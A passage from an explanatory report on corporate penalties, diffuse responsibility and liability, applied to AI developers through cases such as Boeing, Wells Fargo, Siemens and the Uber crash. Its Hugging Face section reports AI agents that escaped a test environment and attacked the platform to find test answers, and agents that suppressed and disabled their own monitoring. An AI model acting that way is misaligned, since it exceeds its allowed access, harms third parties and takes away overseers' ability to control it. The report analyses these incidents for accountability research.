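- In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but in December a judge rejected the deal.
- In May 2025 prosecutors agreed not to prosecute, and in November the judge dismissed the charge at their request.

In return, Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion, and Fortune (2025) reports that it may choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. According to Insurance Journal, the judge wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he had no authority to reject it. An appeals court ruled against the victims' families in March 2026, and *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reports that the court refused to rehear the case in May.

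Shareholders sued again over the door panel. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) describes their theory that directors should face stiffer liability when a company fails again after promising reform. Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026 because the directors had paid attention to safety and had not ignored a clear warning. The committee meetings held after the first lawsuit therefore helped protect the directors from liability in the second.

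### Wells Fargo's sales targets

Wells Fargo gave its branch staff demanding targets for selling accounts and cards. Thousands of employees met them by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. This continued for about 14 years, according to RegReport (2020). Before 2016 the bank mostly responded by firing the staff involved, about 5,300 people over five years, while managers kept the targets in place.

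In September 2016 regulators and the city of Los Angeles fined Wells Fargo $185 million, about three days' profit. Public anger did the bank more damage than the fine. Congress questioned the chief executive, John Stumpf, who resigned in October, and the bank ended its sales targets for branch staff the same month. This is a clear example of a company dropping a harmful target after a penalty, even a small one. The much larger penalty of $3 billion came in 2020, more than three years later.

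Stumpf lost far more than Muilenburg did. RegReport puts the pay he forfeited or returned at about $70 million, and he also paid a $17.5 million penalty and accepted a lifetime ban from banking. The bank's board had recovered much of that pay by 2017, before the regulator acted against him. In 2020 the regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, announced that it was seeking $25 million from Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches (OCC, 2020). She settled in 2023 for $17 million and a ban (OCC, 2023). She also pleaded guilty to obstructing bank examiners and received probation.

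The regulator also pursued people who had failed to stop the abuses. JD Supra reports that the former chief risk officer paid $1.25 million and the former head of human resources paid $2.25 million. According to OCC (2025), Claudia Russ Anderson, a risk officer for the branches, failed to credibly challenge the bonus program. An AI developer's head of safety could face a similar accusation for not challenging a launch bonus that gave researchers a reason to skip tests.

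Some of these penalties came very late and were then sharply reduced. PYMNTS's *OCC Announces 3 Enforcement Actions Against Wells Fargo Leaders* reports that in January 2025 the OCC ordered Anderson and two former auditors to pay $10 million, $7 million and $1.5 million respectively. The auditors appealed, and three months later the OCC settled with them for $100,000 and $50,000, nearly nine years after the sales targets had ended.

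The Federal Reserve, which supervises the bank's parent company, used a different kind of penalty in 2018, when it barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its existing size until the bank improved its controls. The limit stayed in place until 2025. Other problems continued in the meantime. In 2022 another regulator ordered the bank to pay $3.7 billion for misconduct involving car loans, mortgages and deposit accounts, some of which had continued after the sales scandal broke.

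### What changed at Siemens

Siemens, a German engineering company, paid about $1.4 billion in bribes to officials around the world. *Siemens Aktiengesellschaft*, a statement by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), says that the managing board knew of bribery in two of the company's largest divisions and that its controls were ineffective. When it announced the settlement, the SEC said senior leaders had "tolerated and even rewarded" bribery. WilmerHale's *Siemens Agrees to Record-Setting $800 Million in FCPA Penalties* puts the total penalties in the United States and Germany at $1.6 billion. Siemens also had to accept an independent monitor for four years.

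Most of the leadership changes came before the American penalties. German police raided Siemens's offices in November 2006. The chairman and chief executive both left in 2007, and the company hired an outsider, Peter Löscher, to run it. Governance Intelligence reports that Siemens replaced much of its staff. By the December 2008 settlement, it had more than 500 people working on compliance and had spent $150 million on reforms, according to Mondaq (2008).

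Siemens also demanded money from its former leaders. The former chairman agreed to pay €5 million and the former chief executive €2 million, without admitting wrongdoing, while insurers paid the company €100 million. Löscher had not worked at Siemens during the bribery, so he had little reason to protect those who had. The company sold trains, power stations and hospital equipment to governments, so a ban from public contracts could have cost it far more than $1.6 billion. American prosecutors let it plead guilty to accounting offenses instead of bribery, which helped it avoid such a ban.

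At the time of the settlement, the American government called Siemens's reforms "extraordinary", but it was too early to know whether they would last. Canadian Manufacturing later reported that confidential documents, including the monitor's reports, contained warnings that independent resellers could pass on bribes for Siemens. Public records from China suggest that problems with resellers continued into the pandemic.

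It may also be easier to control bribery, for example by requiring two signatures on every payment to a consultant, than to improve safety effort that managers can't see.

### Why a fine can leave decisions unchanged

In all four cases, shareholders paid most of the penalty, though most shareholders had no part in the harmful choices. Prosecutors seldom charge the people who made those choices. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett studied agreements from 2001 to 2014 in which prosecutors deferred or dropped charges against a company. *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, which builds on that work, reports that prosecutors charged individuals in connection with only 34% of the agreements. Of the 414 people charged, most were low-level employees, and only 30.9% received a prison sentence.

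A corporate fine also leaves each employee's bonus and targets unchanged unless someone revises them. In the invented firm described earlier, the research lead skips the thorough tests largely because of a $40,000 bonus. If the firm pays a $100 million fine and keeps the same bonus plan, the lead has almost the same reasons to skip the next set of tests. Texas City's managers faced much the same choice while cost control determined half of their bonus. Wells Fargo removed the incentive when it ended its sales targets.

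The delay matters too, because the people who learn from a penalty may not be the ones who made the choice.

| Company | Harmful conduct began | First large penalty | Chief executive when the company paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP, Texas City | 1999 | 2005 | The person who had ordered the cuts |
| Boeing, 737 MAX | 2016 | 2021 | A successor from the board |
| Wells Fargo | About 2002 | 2016 | In the job since 2007, and resigned a month later |
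| Siemens | By 2001 | 2007 | An outsider, hired that year |

The table dates Boeing's conduct from the deception of the FAA, although the company had decided to avoid simulator training years earlier. BP's case shows that penalizing a company soon after an accident is not enough. OSHA fined BP within six months of the explosion, but the cost cuts were six years old by then, and managers had been earning bonuses for them in the meantime.

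A limit on growth might affect decision-makers more than a fine does. After the door panel blew off, the FAA limited Boeing's 737 MAX production to 38 planes a month for well over a year. Managers whose bonuses depend on output or growth can't meet their targets under such a limit, even if they own little stock. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a ban on releasing new models until it had improved its testing. Neither Boeing's case nor Wells Fargo's shows how well such limits work, since both companies were also paying large penalties and replacing their leaders.

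### How often penalized companies offend again

*Corporate Crime and Punishment* uses Garrett's data to count repeat offenders among public companies that federal prosecutors acted against between 2001 and 2018. After merging cases about the same conduct, it found 348 prosecutions of 272 companies. Fifty-one of the companies, or about 19%, were prosecuted more than once. HSBC, for example, paid $1.9 billion under a 2012 agreement with prosecutors after admitting that it had helped drug cartels launder money. It made a second agreement over currency fraud in January 2018, about a month after the first expired, and a third over tax evasion in 2019.

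The repeat offenders were much larger than the companies that prosecutors caught once. Their fines were about twice as big in dollars but averaged only 0.42% of their market value, compared with 19.67% for the companies caught once. The obvious interpretation is that big companies offend again because their fines are too small relative to their size to deter them.

Size could explain the pattern without any failure of deterrence. Suppose every group of 10,000 employees has a 2% chance of producing a prosecution in a given decade. A company with 200,000 employees then has a 33% chance of at least one prosecution, compared with 2% for a company with 10,000. The larger company will have many more repeat prosecutions even if its staff behave just as well, and its fines will look small relative to its value. The average fine as a percentage of company value can also mislead, because a few tiny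 companies with ruinous fines would raise it a great deal.

*Corporate Crime and Punishment* also reports a steep rise in repeat offending over the period. Part of that rise comes from the method, which counted a company as a repeat offender only from its second prosecution after the start of 2001. There could therefore be very few repeat offenders in the first few years. But the 19% figure is too low, because a company first prosecuted in 2017 had little time to be prosecuted again.

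*Soft on Corporate Crime*, a report by the campaign group Public Citizen, also lists 38 companies that faced a new federal criminal case after an earlier agreement had let them avoid conviction. Of these, 24 received another such agreement. In a later report, Public Citizen found that 15% of agreements with large companies involved repeat offenders. The figures show that prosecutors often give companies a second chance, but we can't tell from them how many companies would have offended again after a harsher penalty.

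Shirley's *Crime and Punishment* compares companies that signed deferred prosecution agreements with companies that pleaded guilty. Those with agreements were less likely to be punished for later crimes or accounting misconduct, but more likely to break other regulations. Prosecutors choose which companies get an agreement and may favor those that already seem likely to reform, so the penalty may not have caused the difference.

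All of this research also has to rely on misconduct that someone discovered. The American government publishes no measure of how much corporate crime occurs. A penalized company may attract more inspectors and whistleblowers, so it could behave better than before and still get caught more often.

### The harms that penalties prevent

BP and Boeing are famous partly because they failed twice. A company that paid a penalty and then had no second disaster is much less likely to become a case study, so a list of well-known cases will make penalties look less effective than they are.

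Suppose 100 companies each have a disaster, and without a penalty 30 of them would have another within ten years. Regulators fine all 100, and the fines halve the risk. Fifteen companies then have a second disaster, and journalists and legislators ask why the fines did not work. The fines prevent a second disaster at another 15, but nobody can tell which ones. Someone who studied only the 15 repeat offenders would wrongly conclude that the fines had failed.

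Cases like Siemens can also lead to the opposite error, which is to credit penalties with changes they didn't cause. Companies often come to regulators' attention after an unusually bad period, which is partly luck, so many would improve somewhat without a fine. Some would also have replaced their leaders after the scandal anyway. Siemens replaced its leaders before it paid any of its large penalties, although the prospect of those penalties may have been one reason.

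Penalties can also make other companies more careful. *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), by the economist Matthew Johnson, provides good evidence of this. From 2009, OSHA issued a press release whenever a proposed fine was above a certain amount, usually $40,000. Workplaces with fines just above and just below the cutoff had committed similar violations, but only those above it got the publicity. Inspectors later found 73% fewer violations at nearby workplaces in the same industry when a fine had led to a press release than when it had fallen just below the cutoff. The study measures the effect of publicity, so it can't show how much a bigger fine would add, but it shows that a large part of a penalty's effect can occur at companies that never paid it.

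To measure the effect of the penalties themselves, researchers would need to compare companies that did similar things but received different penalties for reasons unrelated to how careful they were. Changes in the law might make this possible. Congress raised OSHA's maximum fines by 78% in 2016, but many states run their own workplace safety programs, and some were slow to follow. Researchers could compare similar companies in these states and in states where the increase took effect sooner, before and after the change. They should count injuries from hospital records, because higher fines might lead companies to underreport them.

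To learn whether it matters who pays, researchers would also need to compare companies that took back executives' pay or changed their targets with similar companies that only paid the fine. Wells Fargo and Siemens did more to their leaders than BP did, but they differed from it in too many other ways for the comparison to mean much.

If a penalty cut the ten-year risk of a second disaster from 30% to 15%, such a study would have to follow about 120 companies in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. There are far fewer leading AI developers than that, so the best evidence on how they will respond to penalties will probably have to come from other industries, or from smaller, more frequent events such as skipped tests and delayed launches.

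## Safety decisions spread over many people

The earlier comparison of one person's costs and gains assumed that this person alone decides whether to run the safety tests. At a large AI developer, dozens of people may have some say, and most of them could truthfully tell an investigator that they decided very little.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. So many officials contribute to a government decision, he argued, that it can be hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson thought it a mistake to blame only the person at the top or only the organization as a whole. He held that people are responsible for what they personally contributed, unless they acted in excusable ignorance or had no real choice.

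The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six cancer patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Software bugs, poor testing and exaggerated claims about the machine's reliability all contributed, so many people had a part in the harm. Nissenbaum listed people's habit of blaming the computer as a separate obstacle to accountability, and it matters more now than it did then.

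### Missing knowledge, authority or concern

Sometimes no one person knows enough to prevent an accident. Suppose a tester notices that a new model occasionally invents results, and a salesperson knows that a hospital will soon use the model to check drug doses. Neither has a strong reason to stop the launch, though anyone who knew both facts would have one. Threatening them with penalties does little good. The company has to bring the facts together, and liability gives it some reason to.

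In other cases people know about the danger but lack the authority to act. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets argued against launching in the cold, but their managers overruled them. Larger personal penalties for those engineers would not have prevented the launch, because they were already trying to stop it.

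People may also know about a danger and be able to act, but assume that someone else will. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom with someone who then seemed to have a seizure. When students thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. When they thought four others could hear it too, 31% did. Real emergencies can go better. In a study of street fights caught on security cameras in three countries, at least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten, though a fight is easier to notice than a badly run test.

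### One hundredth of the loss

Even people who feel responsible may have little financial reason to act. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström studied groups whose members share a joint result and where nobody can see how hard each member works.

Suppose 100 engineers share all of a company's losses equally, each bearing 1%. Each can cut the company's expected loss by $100,000 by working late for a few nights, but would pay $5,000 to avoid doing so. An engineer's own share of the benefit is only $1,000, so none of them works late. If all 100 did, each would be $95,000 better off than if nobody did. But whatever the others do, each engineer is $4,000 better off not working late.

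Holmström proved that no other way of dividing the loss would fix this for everyone. An engineer takes the right amount of care only if each extra dollar the company loses costs that engineer a dollar. For this to hold for all 100 engineers, they would have to pay a total of $100 for each dollar lost, but dividing the loss among them means they pay only $1 in total.

The members' losses therefore have to add up to more than the company's. In this example, an engineer who bore 5% of the loss would stay late, but 100 such engineers would together pay five times what the company lost. A company could approximate this by canceling everyone's bonus after a serious accident. That would give colleagues a reason to watch each other, but it would also punish 99 careful people for one person's carelessness, and the bonuses would have to be large.

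In the earlier examples, a small shareholding reduced an engineer's gains from skipping a test as much as the losses. But the engineer bears the whole burden of working late nights.

Adding reviewers can make a dangerous flaw more likely to be missed. If five people each have an independent 50% chance of spotting the flaw, all five will miss it about 3% of the time. But if each relies on the other four and skims the report, so that their chance of spotting the flaw falls to 10%, all five will miss it 59% of the time, compared with 50% for one careful reviewer working alone.

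### Who sets safety effort at an AI developer

Much of a model's safety effort depends on four decisions, and different people take them.

Senior research leaders divide up computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received anything close to that and that leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more. When Jan Leike left the team in 2024, he said it had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

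Testers choose which tests to run, but other people usually set the schedule. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who tested GPT-4 said some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

Published safety frameworks are clearest about who makes the launch decision. Under OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, a group of staff gives advice, the chief executive or someone they choose decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's 2024 policy gives the equivalent decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". Google DeepMind's 2025 framework leaves it to an "appropriate" governance body, which makes it harder for an outsider to know whom to blame.

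The frameworks generally say less about who decides how closely to monitor models during development.

| Decision | Who mainly takes it | Who else influences it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for safety work | Senior research leaders | Safety leads, who ask for it |
| Length of testing | Whoever sets the launch schedule | Testers, who choose how to use the time |
| Monitoring during development | Probably research and security managers | Engineers who run the experiments |
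| Launch date | The chief executive or a delegate | Staff advisers and the board |

On paper, a chief executive who signs off on a launch is clearly responsible for it. But by then other people have decided how much computing power to use and set most of the schedule, and the chief executive may see only a summary of the results. A model can also cause harm while the company is still testing it, before anyone has to approve a launch.

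### How developers hand responsibility along

Engineers often place responsibility elsewhere in the chain of work. For a 2023 paper on "dislocated accountabilities", David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects about responsible AI guidelines, under which engineers are supposed to consider how their systems might do harm. Many of the engineers did not think they had the power, ability or responsibility to address such questions.

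Widder and Nafus connect this to modularity, which means building software from separate parts so that nobody has to understand all of it. The developer of a general-purpose component can say that any harm depends on how the next person uses it, and the next person can say that they only used what they were given. Some of the remaining ethical work went to low-status staff, who presumably had little power to delay anything.

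Modularity also makes large software projects possible, so a developer can't just give it up. Twenty-seven interviews can show how engineers reason, but not how common that reasoning is. The interviews probably included few of the people who train the largest models today, and some of those people clearly do feel responsible. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that more than a thousand staff at top AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for slower development of the most advanced models. Most of the signers probably lacked the authority to slow development themselves.

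### What the Uber crash cost the people involved

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. She was looking down toward her phone until about a second before the impact.

The US National Transportation Safety Board gave the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause, but it also found serious faults in how Uber ran the tests. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her but never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not designed the software to expect people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the software was driving. A few months earlier, it had also cut the crew in each car from two people to one.

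Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operation, warned executives by email that accidents were damaging a test car nearly every other day. So at least some of the people with authority knew some of the relevant facts.

| | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|
| Rafaela Vasquez | Charged with negligent homicide in 2020. Pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation |
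| Uber | A prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges in 2019. It settled with members of Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum |
| Other test drivers in Arizona | About 300 lost their jobs when Uber ended testing there |
| Eric Meyhofer, head of the self-driving unit | Stayed in charge until Uber agreed to sell the unit in December 2020 |

The researcher Madeleine Elish calls someone in Vasquez's position a moral crumple zone. A car's front crumples to protect the passengers, and a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system they barely controlled.

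Vasquez was partly to blame, since Uber paid her to watch the road. But her conviction gives test drivers a reason to pay attention and managers very little reason to keep a second person in the car. Prosecutors could use a video to show what Vasquez was doing in the last few seconds before the crash, but they would have found it much harder to prove that whoever removed the second person from the car had caused this death.

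### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

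California sued OpenAI on 16 November, blaming choices that people made. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI decided to use a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI runs experiments without safeguards that it includes in its public products, that it broke its own internal policies, and that its culture put growth and speed ahead of safety.

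The state says OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped the test environment. If staff missed the signs, nobody knew enough to act, and better monitoring might have prevented the attack. But if they saw the signs and carried on, someone lacked the authority or the will to stop the experiments. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, which is consistent with staff missing the signs but doesn't prove that they did.

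California's suit names two OpenAI entities and "Does 1-100", placeholders for defendants the state may identify later. It names no individual, whereas the Florida Attorney General seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable in an earlier suit about ChatGPT. California may have found it hard to tell who decided what. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

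California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Xinhua reports that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which is negligible for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A court could count violations differently, though. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order changes to how the company operates.

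Hugging Face, OpenAI's victim, has put less pressure on OpenAI. Slabe (2026) points out in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that Hugging Face did not sue, and instead formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage. Slabe considers this rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. The two companies may have agreed on compensation in private.

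OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). This reply has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own, but a practice can be careless even if all the leading companies share it. OpenAI also listed what it had done since July, including a technical report, an independent investigation, notices to affected organizations and stronger safeguards (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). It said it was isolating its test environments better, restricting their internet access and adding monitoring. In August it said it would slow the pace of model development while it overhauled its research and training systems (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After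 Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

If OpenAI did slow down, it incurred a real cost about three months before California sued. Embarrassment, the prospect of legal trouble or genuine alarm could explain the slowdown. It is also unclear who at OpenAI bore the cost.

So far no one at OpenAI appears to have lost their position or pay over the decisions that preceded the attack. At the start of October the company fired three safety staff for reasons that are in dispute. Two had worked on its investigation of the attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI says all three repeatedly broke its rules on sensitive information, and it did not link the firings to METR or the attack (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over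 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The three say colleagues are now afraid to speak up. If so, the people who can act on problems will learn about them later, whatever the reason for the firings.

There is a similar dispute about who is responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that did this, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

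In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to how companies and officials talk about the attack. If investigators concentrate on how "rogue" agents behaved rather than on what managers decided, they risk helping the company defend itself. Nissenbaum had the same worry about blaming the computer. Investigators need to know why the models behaved as they did, because that affects which precautions would have worked. But the agents' behavior can't explain why people tested them under those conditions.

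### Negligence law that examines people

One response is to have courts examine more closely what individuals did. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, argues that most proposals for AI liability focus on the technology, which lets engineers distance themselves from the harm. In a negligence case, the court instead considers whether the people who designed, tested and maintained a system were careful enough. The standard depends on the job, so a court might compare a model builder with someone who has a doctorate in machine learning, and a data cleaner with an ordinary graduate.

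Under one approach Choi describes, the law could treat AI engineers as ordinary employees, and their employers would share the liability, defend them in court and buy insurance. This is close to the present situation, and engineers would bear little of the cost. Companies might also try to escape liability by giving more of the work to contractors.

Alternatively, the law could treat AI engineers as professionals, like doctors. A doctor is negligent only if they depart from an established custom of the profession, and where there are several schools of thought, following any of them is enough. Choi thinks this standard might suit AI because AI methods change quickly. But it would also protect careless customs. If no developer allowed more than a week for testing, an engineer who allowed a week would usually not be found negligent, though Choi expects courts to reject obviously unacceptable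 practices.

When many people share a safety decision, requiring a licensed professional to sign for the work can make specific people answerable for it. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. A steel company had proposed a change to the design, and several firms had handled the drawings. But the law required a licensed engineer to seal the plans, and Missouri revoked the licenses of two engineers at the firm that had sealed them. They could no longer practice in the state, and no employer could take on that penalty for them.

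An equivalent sign-off system for AI would need licenses and an agreed standard of good practice, and neither exists yet. The person signing would also need the power to refuse, a difficulty that also arises when banks have to name the manager responsible for each area. Negligence law would still require an injury, so nobody could sue for negligence over a skipped test that led to no harm.

### Offenses that need no guilty individual

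Spreading decisions over many people creates a different problem in criminal law, which usually requires that someone had a guilty mind. In the United States, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of work and at least partly for the company's benefit. When AI agents do something that would be criminal if a person did it, there may be no employee who committed a crime.

American courts have sometimes combined what different employees knew. In a 1987 case, the Bank of New England had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The court let the jury treat the bank as knowing everything its employees knew between them, even if no single employee knew enough to see the violation. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, thinks such doctrines could help courts deal with AI. They would help least when no one at the company knew any of the important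 facts.

Slabe proposes a new offense that would not depend on what anyone knew. Prosecutors would have to show that a company had developed and deployed an AI system, even if only internally, and that the system caused harm above a set threshold. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe bases the offense on a British law under which a large organization is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

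Slabe's offense could improve on ordinary strict liability, which can discourage a company from investigating its own staff. A company with no records would have no defense, so it would have to write down who approved an experiment, what they knew and which precautions they considered. Managers could use the same records to decide on bonuses and dismissals.

A company may also produce records that look good in court but change little in practice, as some bankers seem to do. Slabe argues that convicting a company affects the people behind it, because a conviction puts shareholders' money and officers' careers at risk. The evidence on careers only partly supports this. Managers whom regulators name usually suffer serious career damage, but when an offense doesn't require a guilty individual, the case may end without anyone being named.

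Another proposal, by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, is to treat a company's AI systems as its employees, so that their actions count as the company's. Slabe objects that the company's guilt would then not depend on how good its safeguards are. A careful developer and a careless one would be equally guilty after the same accident, although the careful one would presumably have fewer accidents.

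### When AI systems do much of the work

AI agents have no shares, savings or careers to lose, so liability can directly influence fewer tasks as agents do more of the work. Liability can still influence the people who set the agents' tasks and limits.

Replacing most engineers with AI agents might help in some ways. If five engineers directing AI agents replaced the 100 in the earlier example, each would bear 20% of the company's loss. Staying late would then save each of them $20,000, four times what it costs them. A court or an employer could also more easily work out who had decided what.

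But the five engineers would know much less about the work. If their agents took 10,000 actions a day and the engineers could read 500, 95% would go unread. The natural solution is to have other AI systems read the rest. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many leading developers already rely mainly on AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. That may work well most of the time, but Boone notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

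*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests a way for courts to trace harm back to people in such cases. A court would map how the people, companies and AI systems involved affected each other. It would also examine what each system was built to pursue, what it could predict and what safeguards it had. The system would bear no blame itself, but these features would be evidence about the people who shaped it. For instance, if a developer gave its agents an ambitious goal and weak safeguards, a court could treat the weak safeguards as a sign that the developer took too little care. The map might show that the developer was at fault rather than a customer, but the court would still need internal records to find out which manager approved the safeguards.

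Petrin expects that in the long term courts may largely stop looking for personal fault, including that of managers, and ask instead whether the company as a whole met an objective standard of care. For now, he finds that courts can usually trace AI harms to a company's failures in design, testing or supervision, and that real gaps in liability are probably rare.

Victims might do well under such a system, since they would not have to find out which employee made the mistake. Its effect on safety effort would depend on the company, because no court would look for the person responsible, and only the company's own decisions about pay, promotion and dismissal would pass its losses on to that person. As with the engineer who skips backups, those decisions work best when managers can see the safety decision itself. Managers might not be able to read 10,000 agent actions a day, but they could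 require a named person to approve the limits on each large experiment before it starts, and check whether that person had time to read what they approved.

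## How competition between developers changes the calculation

A manager responsible for approving an experiment may still approve it too quickly if a rival is about to release a similar model. The earlier comparison of one person's costs and gains used a fixed value for skipping a safety step, but in a race that value depends on what competitors do. Race pressure is the gain a decision-maker expects from releasing before rivals, or the loss they expect from releasing after them.

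### Trading safety for speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and only the winner gets the prize. Each team has a random skill level and chooses a safety level from 0% to 100%. Safety slows a team down, so its speed is its skill minus its safety. The fastest team wins, and its safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster and every team gets nothing.

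Teams also differ in how much they mind losing, a parameter called enmity in the model. A rival's safe success is worth nothing to a team with an enmity of 1 and as much as winning to a team with an enmity of 0.

If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, all of them choose the same safety level:

*s = μ / (n × e)*

Here *n* is the number of teams, *e* is enmity, and *μ* is the gap in skill between the best and worst possible team. A result above 1 means full safety. With *μ* set at 1, the model gives these safety levels:

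| | 2 teams | 4 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's safe win is worth nothing (*e* = 1) | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| A rival's safe win is worth half as much as one's own (*e* = 0.5) | 100% | 50% | 20% |

A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut does harm only if the team wins, and a team with nine rivals will probably lose anyway, so it risks less by cutting safety than a team with fewer rivals does.

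A leading team also takes fewer precautions when its rival is close behind. Suppose two teams can see each other's skill and gain nothing from the other's success. A leader that is 10 points ahead can maintain only 10% safety, because at any higher level the rival could drop most of its precautions and overtake. With a 40-point lead, it can maintain 40%. The average lead between two teams is 33 points, so safety averages 33%, compared with 50% when neither team knows where it stands. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised that the race was more dangerous when the teams knew each other's skill.

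The model assumes that there is one prize and that safety effort always slows developers down. Real developers release many models and can earn a lot while in second place, so the model's percentages mean little, though the directions of the effects it predicts are more believable.

### Liability before and after the finish

The model leaves out liability, but it is easy to add. Suppose the winner has to pay damages if its AI causes a disaster that the company and the courts survive. If *L* is the damages as a fraction of the prize, the safety level becomes:

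*s = (μ(1 + L)/n + L) / (e + L)*

With an enmity of 1 and damages worth a quarter of the prize, safety rises from 50% to 70% for two teams and from 25% to 45% for four. The teams are still racing, but each has more to lose from an unsafe win and knows that its rivals do too. A team that slows down therefore loses less ground to its rivals than it would if it alone were liable.

If only one of two teams is liable, perhaps because the other is in a country whose courts ignore such claims, the liable team chooses 67% safety and its chance of winning falls from 50% to 44%. Its rival, facing a slower opponent, can also slow down a little and chooses 60% safety. One-sided liability therefore still improves safety in this model, though the liable company has good reason to complain.

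Liability improves safety much less if developers face it only after the race is over. By then the winner may be so rich that damages hardly matter, or so important to its government that nobody dares to collect them. If two teams think there is only a one in ten chance that the winner will pay, safety rises from 50% to just 52%. Serious lawsuits often take years, while the leading developers now release new models every few months. A fine for skipping a required test, or a ban on releases, can affect a company while it is still racing.

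### Customers who pay for safer models

Developers' customers may also pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about canceling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of such errors, so they will pay higher fees for a safer model. They can also pay for extra safety training themselves.

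Competition between the agencies makes them spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others. The developer may spend too little because it has to bargain over its fees and so collects only part of the benefit its safety work creates.

Tsoy then makes the developer liable for accidents too. The incentive to invest in safety depends on two numbers multiplied together. One is the margin, meaning the gap between the most any customer would pay and the costs that no safety work can remove. The other is the accident cost that safety work can remove. In this invented example, both are in cents per unit sold:

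| | Margin | Removable accident cost | Margin × removable cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer not liable | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Liable mostly for avoidable accidents | 58 | 2 | 116 |
| Liable mostly for unavoidable accidents | 50 | 1.1 | 55 |

Liability raises safety investment when spending on safety can reduce liability costs. When most of those costs are fixed, liability acts more like a tax, shrinking the business and leaving less reason to improve the product. If lawmakers only shift existing liability from the agencies to the developer, investment stays the same because the developer raises its fees to match. This resembles the neutrality result for employers and employees.

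In a brief extension, Tsoy adds rival developers and finds that fees fall but safety investment does not. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about competition because the teams in their model race to finish first, while nobody in Tsoy's model gains by being early. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that AI does not let one business drive out the others.

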